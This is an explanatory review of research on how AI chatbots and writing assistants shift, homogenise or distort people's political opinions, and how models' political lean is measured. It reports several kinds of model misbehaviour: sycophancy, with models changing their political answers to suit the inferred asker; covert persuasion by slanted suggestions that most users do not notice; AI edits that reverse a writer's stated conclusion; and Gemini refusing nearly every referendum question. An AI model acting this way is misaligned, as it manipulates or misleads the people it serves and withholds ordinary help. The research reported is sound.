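In the autocomplete experiments, the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided. Most people use systems that nobody has instructed to be one-sided, and any slant in those is likely to be milder. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether this milder slant affects readers.

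The 1,912 American participants read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for university courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read summaries from either Wikipedia or OpenAI's GPT-4o. For some of the GPT-4o summaries, they simply asked the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the others, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions to adopt. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

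| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The last column shows the difference divided by the typical spread of people's answers, which makes experiments with different scales comparable. In the 2023 writing experiment, the shift in the survey was about 0.2 on this measure. The ordinary GPT-4o summary therefore had a smaller effect than the one-sided writing assistant, but about as large an effect as a summary with a deliberate conservative slant.

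The liberal summaries moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about 0.2 points each. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may write a less convincing conservative account because the instruction conflicts with the model's own lean.

The result for the ordinary summaries is less certain. The difference is statistically significant across all readers, but not within the liberal, moderate or conservative groups, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in these groups. A very small effect could produce this pattern, but so could chance. The comparison with Wikipedia also doesn't show which of the two texts is slanted. Shu and colleagues partly address this by showing that GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to many similar events, including anti-union protests and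 race riots against Black Americans.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's ordinary political lean influences people in conversation and found no effect. They surveyed 43 models and picked those with the most liberal and the most conservative answers on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered a proposal on each topic, in many cases after a three-minute chat with one of these models. When the researchers told the model only to stay on topic and behave naturally, the chat changed the share of people who took the model's side by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Instructing the model to argue its side added 10.6 points. The researchers stopped recruiting early because more participants were very unlikely to change the first result.

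These findings may be compatible. When the model had no instructions, only 50% of chats ended on the side its survey answers predicted, compared with 60% when it was instructed to argue. The lean in its survey answers may hardly have appeared in the conversations, where users also chose what to ask, but everyone who read a GPT-4o summary received whatever slant it contained. Aldahoul and colleagues also recorded only whether people supported or opposed a proposal, a measure that detects small shifts less well than a five-point scale. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model's ordinary lean has little or no effect in a single sitting, while a one-sided instruction that the user cannot see has a substantial effect.

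### How an unnoticed slant might work

Learning new arguments from the suggestions probably does not fully explain the autocomplete results, because people who read the AI's arguments in a list changed their views less. In the 2023 experiment, the slant also appeared from the first sentence of people's posts, whereas Jakesch and colleagues reason that good arguments would have won people over gradually. Laziness does not explain everything either, because even participants who spent four to six minutes on five sentences wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's view.

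Another possibility is that people persuade themselves by writing the argument. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the *Science Advances* paper's lead author, described three versions of this idea to Dolan. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, much as an observer would. Or writing may make one side's arguments easier to recall when they answer the survey question. She said the experiments could not distinguish between these versions.

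This explanation may also cover the people who accepted none of the suggested words, because a writer can reject every word and still write an essay around the assistant's ideas. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 such sessions. Writers often judged a suggestion before they had finished working out their own idea, and then followed the direction it suggested. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control throughout because they could always edit the text.

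Participants in the history experiment wrote nothing, so self-persuasion cannot explain its results. The likely causes are framing (how a text describes events) and selection (which facts it includes or emphasises). The experiment shows that these can change opinions without any false statement, but it does not separate their effects.

Finally, people may be less guarded because they do not think anyone is trying to persuade them. Consistent with this, even among people whose assistant in 2023 argued against their own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. But failing to notice the slant may not have caused the shift in their views. A proper test would give everyone the same slanted text and tell only some people about the slant. The warnings in the second *Science Advances* experiment come close to such a test, and they made no detectable difference. Either being less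 guarded was not the main cause of the shift, or the warnings did not make people more guarded.

### Why warnings failed

Some participants in that experiment read a warning about the AI's bias before writing, and others learned about the bias immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor and one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team told people to be careful because the AI was biased. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

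The failure is surprising because Orchinik and Rand's short warning cut the effect of a persuasive chatbot by about half, and an accusation of party bias also weakened persuasion in conversation. One likely reason for the difference is that people who distrust a chatbot can question its claims and argue back, as those who had read about party bias did. A writer probably asks whether a suggestion suits the sentence, and a one-sided argument can do so. Most participants also saw no bias in the suggestions, which made it hard to correct for.

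If people's views shift because they write the argument themselves, a warning may also target the wrong thing. It gives them a reason to distrust the assistant, but by the end they are relying on an essay they regard as their own. That would explain why warning them afterwards did not help. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion to work.

All this is conjecture, because nobody has tried the same warning in both settings. The experiment also spread its 1,097 participants over four topics and several groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

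In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, based on the writer's paragraph, their notes or only their rating of the issue. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Readers who weren't told which version they were reading rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, in the AI version.

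Most writers had said they would not want this. Yet the researchers showed some of another 669 writers a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, and those writers edited no more often than the rest and liked the AI's version just as much. They may have thought the clearer prose was worth the distortion. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Röttger and colleagues reduced the distortion by having a second model score several drafts and pick one, but writers were then less willing to accept the results. The distortion also affects people who never use the tool, since a separate group of readers found AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive when the distortion was greater.

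As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help. This fits what Bhat and colleagues observed, because the assistant then has less chance to supply the first idea. Nobody has yet shown that this habit protects people's opinions.

### Months of use

People use autocomplete and chatbots again and again, but these experiments measured opinion around a single session. Daniel Karell, the senior author of the history study, calls its effects modest in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* but thinks they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. Whether they do depends largely on how much of one shift remains when the next arrives. If every session pushes equally hard in the same direction, the total approaches a ceiling:

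largest total shift = shift per session ÷ (1 − share that survives until the next session)

The ordinary GPT-4o summaries moved readers by the equivalent of 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If a third of any shift survived for a month, as it did among American voters who had talked to a candidate's chatbot, reading one summary a month could never move a reader by more than about 4 points in total. The maximum would be about 11 points with one summary a week and almost 70 with one a day.

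The last figure is absurd because the hundredth summary would shift opinion less than the first. Readers would already know the arguments, and some might begin to notice the slant. The effects would also add up only if the summaries leaned the same way on the same issue, and most people ask about many different things. But people who come to rely on an assistant may check its suggestions less over time. No experiment has measured any of these tendencies.

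To find out, researchers would have to give people a slanted or a balanced assistant for their real emails and searches, leave it in place for months, and measure their opinions again well after removing it. They would also have to hide the slant from people while they wrote to friends and colleagues, which an ethics committee might well refuse to allow.

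## Whether shared models make people think alike

People's opinions may grow more alike when millions of them consult the same few chatbots. Researchers have good evidence that models from different companies give similar answers, and some evidence that people who write with a chatbot produce more similar texts. They have almost no evidence so far that people's values converge. Public debate often treats these three claims as one.

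### How similar the models are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 requests from real chatbot users that had no single right answer. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these, with 50 answers per request and settings that encourage variety. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the lists for two answers are a and b, then

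similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers averaged it over all 1,225 pairs that the fifty answers make.

When the answers came from a single model, their average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Switching to another company's model added little variety, since the average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

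It is hard to say how surprising these figures are. Randomly chosen pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and any two texts about time will have something in common. Jiang and colleagues say that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. According to *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), Schaeffer and colleagues later re-examined the results using a stricter comparison and found that 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers crossed the similarity threshold. Some of the effect survived, so the models do resemble one another, though less than the raw scores suggest.

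Parikh avoided the problem by counting identical words. He asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick any word. He usually repeated each request eight times per model. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. They agreed much less on some categories, and honesty, the most common virtue, made up only 23% of the answers. Even so, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had comparable human data.

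The models were not simply choosing the most common words. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", but it accounted for only 4 of 828 vegetables, while carrot took 92%. Parikh also scored each model by how unusual its answers were:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 bit if half of the others give it, and 2 bits if a quarter do. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to become more conformist with each release, while the latest generation of Claude became less so.

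Post-training is probably part of the cause. In three model families whose intermediate versions are public, supervised fine-tuning moved models towards the common answers more than any other training stage did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that preference training also contributes. They had 25 people judge each of many pairs of answers, and people often disagreed about which was better. In such cases, the automated raters that developers use in training matched human ratings less well, so they may reward one idea of quality where people have several.

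There is some evidence that AI models are also politically similar. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) tested six models on 77 kinds of writing task covering 107 Swedish political issues. It compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions in the 2026 election campaign. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was xAI's Grok, which deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender.

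### What happens to people's writing

People who use similar models will still write different essays if they ask for different things and rewrite what they get. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chatbot to use as they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users also complained more often that their essay was less creative and did not sound like them.

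Participants were randomly given access to the chatbot, but they chose how much to use it. Of the 55 who had it, just over half had it write less than 40% of their text, and 12 did not let it write any. The rest may have relied on it more because they had no strong view about money to begin with, in which case they would have written more neutral essays anyway. The essays may also differ from what participants believed.

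In Röttger and colleagues' British experiment, AI made people's opinions look more extreme, which seems to contradict this result, but their model always had the writer's own position to work from. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay about money and happiness without stating a position leaves the conclusion to the model as well as the wording, and a cautious model may not reach one.

A second part of Abdulhai and colleagues' work avoids the problem of self-selection. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were fairly small and went in different directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in the same direction, even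 when told to make only minimal edits. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

The students never had the chance to reject these edits, though participants in Röttger and colleagues' study rarely changed the AI's version when they could. Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a large AI conference in 2026. An earlier analysis had attributed 21% of the reviews to AI. Those reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. This comparison is weaker, since reviewers who use AI may differ from those who do not, but it suggests that AI can change the standards people apply as well as their prose.

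### Same code, different ideas

People can word things alike and still think differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separates wording from thinking in computer code. It examines 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where competitors try to solve the same data problem.

He began with a trivial choice, the "seed" that programs using random numbers often include. This is an arbitrary number that makes the results repeatable. Many programmers choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about 42% of the programs with a seed used 42, and by May 2026, 91.9% did. The share was already rising before ChatGPT, but it rose much faster afterwards.

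Burtch then compared the programs by their literal text and, using an embedding model, by what they do. He checked the difference between the two measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest became more alike in their text, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. The same was true among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so newcomers who relied on AI do not explain the result.

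The study is observational, and one of its results points the other way. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, the approaches were slightly more alike too, though this link was about half as strong as the one for the text. Contestants also have a reason to be different that people writing to their member of parliament don't, because an unusual method may win.

Burtch thinks people's choices stay varied when they make them themselves and become more alike when they leave them to the AI. For example, a contestant may specify the algorithm but leave the seed to the AI. In politics, the effect would then depend on what people ask. A voter who asks for help arguing for free childcare has already chosen the conclusion, and the model supplies only reasons and phrases. A voter who asks whether the state should pay for childcare leaves the conclusion to the model. If many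 people do that, their opinions could converge as well as their wording.

### A shift in values that soon faded

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether conversation with a chatbot changes what people consider important. They asked 200 Americans to write advice for people in three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled short descriptions of people with different values. The researchers used the ratings to calculate how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as success and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

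Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty participants each talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The remaining 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the dilemma's considerations. All three chatbot groups moved further towards personal values than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 of the typical spread between people. That is a larger shift than the ordinary GPT-4o history summaries produced. But the difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, in a session that typically lasted less than half an hour.

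All three chatbots pushed people in the same direction, but neither people's values nor their advice became detectably more alike. Both findings can be true because if everyone moves the same distance, the differences between them stay the same. Groups of 50 are also too small to detect modest changes in variety. Because the comparison group read AI text too, the experiment could not detect any convergence caused by reading AI text itself.

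### When a chatbot narrows opinion and when it widens it

Opinions converge if the people furthest from the chatbot's position move the most. As an illustration, suppose that x is a person's view on a scale from 0 to 100 and m is the position of the model. If everyone moves a share w of the way towards the model, then

new view = (1 − w)x + wm

The term wm is the same for everybody, so it shifts the average without affecting the differences between people. Each difference shrinks to (1 − w) of its former size, so the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, shrinks to (1 − w)² of its former size. With w = 0.1, the variance falls to 0.9², or 81% of what it was. Ten rounds would leave 12% if nothing else influenced people in between, but friends, the news and their own experience also influence them.

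The experiments only partly fit this formula. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive chatbots had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed than on the average participant. But in Shu and colleagues' history experiment, liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount, which would shift public opinion without narrowing its range.

The formula also assumes that the model takes the same position with everyone, which a sycophantic model doesn't do. If the model shifts its position halfway toward each user's, w is in effect halved from 0.1 to 0.05, and the variance falls only to about 90% of its original value. If it agrees completely with each user, no one's opinion changes.

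With more than one model, the result depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose two political camps of equal size have average views of 40 and 60, and the views within each camp have a variance of 100. Each camp uses its own model, and w is again 0.1.

| Model positions | Camp averages afterwards | Gap between camps | Variance of the whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone uses a model | 40 and 60 | 20 | 200 |
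| One shared model at 50 | 41 and 59 | 18 | 162 |
| Separate models at 45 and 55 | 40.5 and 59.5 | 19 | 171 |
| Separate models at 10 and 90 | 37 and 63 | 26 | 250 |

In general,

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × gap between the models

The gap between the camps grows only if the models are further apart than the camps were, as in the bottom row. Even then, people within each camp become more alike, with the variance falling from 100 to 81. A survey of one camp would therefore show homogenisation while the country grew more divided. Rival models with moderate positions would bring the camps slightly closer together. Models might end up far apart if companies trained each one on the approval of a politically different group of users.

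### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a *Financial Times* analysis from March 2026, Burn-Murdoch found that today's chatbots resemble the moderate rivals in this example. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four drew committed partisans on both sides away from extreme positions, even when the models had information about the user's politics.

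According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, each chatbot talked only to simulated users, covering 61 topics from an American election survey. Half of the users had a political persona based on the beliefs of real Americans, and the other half had none. Survey data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer determined which users talked to which chatbot.

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, criticises the method in an article for UnHerd (2026). He reports that the analysis calculated each simulated user's new opinion by giving 80% of the weight to the old opinion and 20% to the chatbot's reply, which is the averaging formula with w = 0.2. If he is right, Burn-Murdoch assumed, rather than measured, that people move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot. If one model took the same position with everyone, this assumption alone would cut the variance to 64% of its original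 value.

Burn-Murdoch cited the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues as justification, but Rosen-Birch points out that the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade. When Aldahoul and colleagues let models with a political lean behave naturally, the models' effect on people's opinions was indistinguishable from zero. The *Financial Times* analysis is therefore useful evidence of where the chatbots' answers lie, but not of how much they change real people's opinions.

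It is also unclear whether the answers lie in the centre. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a *Washington Post* test in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, whereas the Swedish researchers found GPT mostly neutral. The two studies used different tasks and different political scales. GPT-5.5 supported a single-payer health system, in which the state pays for everyone's care. This is a left-wing demand in America but would hardly count as one in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most health care.

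*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, raises a similar objection to Burn-Murdoch's scale. Its author discussed the data with him online and concluded that the survey exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans. If so, the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position, and a nudge away from it would be a move within the mainstream, with little bearing on extremism.

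### When moderation is a loss

Moderation is a gain when an extreme belief is false and the chatbot is right. Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agreed that elections had been rigged or that vaccines cause autism, although people who post on social media hold such beliefs more often than the general population. Some people may also accept a correction from a chatbot that they would resent from a person. The writer Dan Williams, quoted in the blog, argues that language models can pass on expert opinion without the condescension people hear in human experts.

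Many political disagreements, however, are about values, and a middle position on a question of values is no more correct than any other. Someone who wants taxes to pay for all childcare and someone who wants them to pay for none may both know the facts. They have learned something if a good argument moves them both towards a partial subsidy, but if they move because every summary presents the subsidy as the sensible option, two positions disappear from public debate without anyone refuting them.

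People with minority opinions would shift the most. In the example with one shared model at 50, a person at 50 does not move, while a person at 90 moves to 86 after one round and to about 82 after two. From Arse to Elbow objects that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right, and that models express conventional wisdom, which is bound to be wrong about many things. A model trained on respectable opinion in 1850 would probably have steered its users away from supporting votes for women.

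Shared mistakes are also harder to correct. When voters misjudge a policy independently, some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic, so many of their errors cancel out. If they all relied on the same mistaken answer, they would err in the same direction, and fewer people would be left to point out the mistake.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews research in linguistics, psychology and computer science. It argues that models draw people towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthier people in rich countries, who are over-represented in the training text, rather than towards a neutral centre. A model could then treat a view as marginal even if that view is common in the world, or in the user's own country.

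Users can ask a chatbot for a minority's case, but it may give a weaker argument than the minority would. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which models that spoke for a group gave only its average opinion, or a stereotype held by outsiders. The user may then reject the minority's view after hearing only the weaker argument.

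## Whether chatbots have political opinions

The calculations above gave each model a single position on a political scale. Researchers measuring that position get different results depending on how they word the question, how they score the answer and who appears to be asking. A person's opinion on the death penalty usually stays the same whoever asks about it. If a chatbot's answer changes depending on who asks, it is less clear that the chatbot has an opinion at all, and harder to predict which way it will influence its users.

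### Measuring a political lean

In the test mentioned in the last section, the *Washington Post* put 30 questions on contested political issues to six models in 2026 and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The figures below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions come from The Decoder.

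| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Mediaite does not label Grok's three figures, so the table assumes they follow the same order as the others. Arya's score is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social media platform, advertises the model as built on conservative principles.

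Only Gemini usually gave both sides, although Mediaite calls both Gemini and Grok by far the most balanced. Grok mostly took one side, and which side depended on the topic. On trans rights, for instance, it gave only the right-leaning position, which is also Elon Musk's. Grok looks fairly moderate when its answers to 30 questions are averaged, but a user who asks a single question will probably hear one side.

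The scoring also assumes that every question has two respectable sides. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and it received credit for balance. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that most Republicans would reject conquest too, so a model that argues only against it is not siding with the Democrats.

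The post's author repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude, removing one constraint after another.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without the whole system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word limit leaves a model little room to present a second side. The system prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one conclusion, though the evidence for this was within the margin of error.

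But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When the author applied a stricter standard to the answers in the bottom row, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, and 10.5% took a solidly left-wing position. Claude was even-handed in 81.1% of its answers. The *Washington Post*'s format therefore seems to have exaggerated how one-sided GPT-5.5 is, but it did not create the lean. Other AI models scored the answers, and the author checked only small samples by hand.

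Another approach is to ask readers to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans rate the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

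The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Participants found these answers less slanted and higher in quality, and were more willing to use the model that wrote them. On the death penalty, a neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and mentioned that American states disagree. Neutral answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "careful", so participants may have been reacting partly to a cautious tone.

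A neutral tone is not always right. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that in 2024 Gemini would not say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more. He wants models to set out the main positions when a dispute is about values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming, though someone still has to decide which kind of question each one is.

The companies' own figures look far more favourable. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. OpenAI sampled ordinary use, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, so its estimate is compatible with the *Washington Post*'s 80%. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

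Hall objects that OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models as judges, and that such judges often disagree with the American public about what is slanted. Model judges also disagree with one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers that Claude marked as not even-handed but another company's model did not, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether both answers had comparable substance.

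### The same question from a different person

In all these tests, the asker said nothing about their own politics. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) examined what happens when the asker reveals them. The researchers first gave six models two political quizzes and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys, without any information about the asker. For each Pew question, they used the survey results to calculate whether the model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'. All six models were closer to the Democrats on between 57% and 63% of the Pew questions.

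On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77% of the time. Adding the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before the same questions and answer options lowered that share to between 14 and 43%, so every model was now closer to Republicans on most questions. When the asker was a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to between 85 and 93%. The Republican sentence also moved five of the six models from the left half of the scale to the right on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz.

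Törnberg and Schimmel think that models fit their answers to the asker even when nobody has described the asker. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they had each model guess which answer the person wanted before giving its own. With no information about the asker, the models guessed the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When asked who was probably asking the questions, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, the usual audit partly measures sycophancy towards an auditor the model assumes is left-leaning.

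The experiment shows that a model's stated position can depend heavily on who is asking. Repeated runs gave much the same result, so random variation does not explain the difference. A score from one standard prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a conservative user will read.

It is less clear why the conservative cue had so much more effect than the progressive one. It moved the answers about eight times as far on the researchers' main measure, which captures how far answers move and not just which party they are closer to. But the models had more room to move right. Going by the midpoints of the ranges, they started out closer to Democrats on about 73.5% of questions. The progressive cue raised this share by 15.5 points out of a possible 26.5, or 58% of the available room. The conservative cue lowered it by 45 points out of a possible 73.5, or 61%. Measured this way, the two cues were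 about equally strong. A model that started near the left end of the scale would show the same asymmetry whether training had made it lean left or it had guessed that a left-leaning academic was asking.

One of Törnberg and Schimmel's own checks is evidence against the explanation that models lean left because they guess an academic is asking. Describing the asker as a student made no difference. Describing them as a retiree or an ordinary American filling in a survey moved the answers right by only about 7% as much as describing them as a conservative did. If the models leaned left mainly to please an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed much more of the lean. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, if such a prompt exists.

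The conservative cue may also have worked partly as an instruction, since a model could read the slightly odd sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models named the Democratic answer as the expected one even without a cue, and that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest right. The second point is weak because there were only six models, and if a cue brings them all to roughly the same place, the one that starts furthest away has to move the most. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that following instructions probably explains part of the effect.

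### Questionnaires, referendums and averages

Most questions in political questionnaires are about general proposals, while voters and politicians also have to decide on particular laws. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested AI models on both in Switzerland, where citizens vote in federal referendums several times a year. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 real referendums after reading the government's short summary of each.

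On the questionnaire, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The further right a party was, the less the models tended to agree with it (average correlation −0.77). On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most often with Die Mitte, a centrist party. A model's political position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums, though only eight models gave enough votes to compare, and Gemini refused almost every time.

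Barmettler suspects that the models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when they read a specific bill. Left-wing parties support change more often than other parties, so a model that starts rejecting proposals will move away from those parties without becoming right-wing. Grok and Mistral's model fit this description well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at nearly the same rate. Mistral's model voted yes on 8.

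Another explanation could be that the models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 agreed with the actual result in 97.9% of the votes, and news reports of those results may well have been in its training data. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agreed with. But Swiss centre parties are often on the winning side, so a model that recalled the winners could look centrist. Among the models whose release dates he knew, agreement with the public was not significantly lower in votes held after their release. But the two models he gives as examples had only eight such votes each, too few to settle the question.

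Where a model appears to stand politically also depends on whom it is compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues asked their 43 models to vote on bills as members of Congress, rule on cases as Supreme Court justices and answer a survey as ordinary voters. Most models looked moderate on the main dimension of party conflict when compared with members of Congress, but every model was on the Democratic side when compared with voters. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when it voted on bills and among the most liberal when it answered as a voter.

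An average can also hide strong positions on single issues. A model that scores −5 on health care and +5 on policing, where 0 is the centre, has the same average as a model with no strong position on either. Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral Large, whose answers were liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than those of the average strong Democrat, while only about 3% were more conservative than those of the average strong Republican. Most of the very liberal positions concerned health care, public spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two partisan averages.

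Longer conversations might bring out a clearer position. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, had eight models act out 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over a union at work, in stages that put growing pressure on them to take a side. On a five-point scale of commitment to a stance, the models scored 3.1 when asked directly and averaged 4.5 in the scenarios. Their political lean hardly changed between the first stage and the last. Seven of the eight leaned left, but the AI judges also gave a deliberately balanced text a mildly left-wing score, so some of that lean may come from the judges.

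Grok's results can depend a lot on which test is used. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes another test, in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news.

| Source | What the test measured | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison | Slant that Americans perceived, by company | xAI's models second furthest left of eight companies |
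| Hall | The same, in a later round with newer models | Furthest left |
| Mediaite | Arguments in 30-word answers | Left more often than right |
| The Star | Bias in answers about the news | Mostly right when biased |
| Khetan and Khetan | Values shown in role play | Slightly right, not clearly different from zero |
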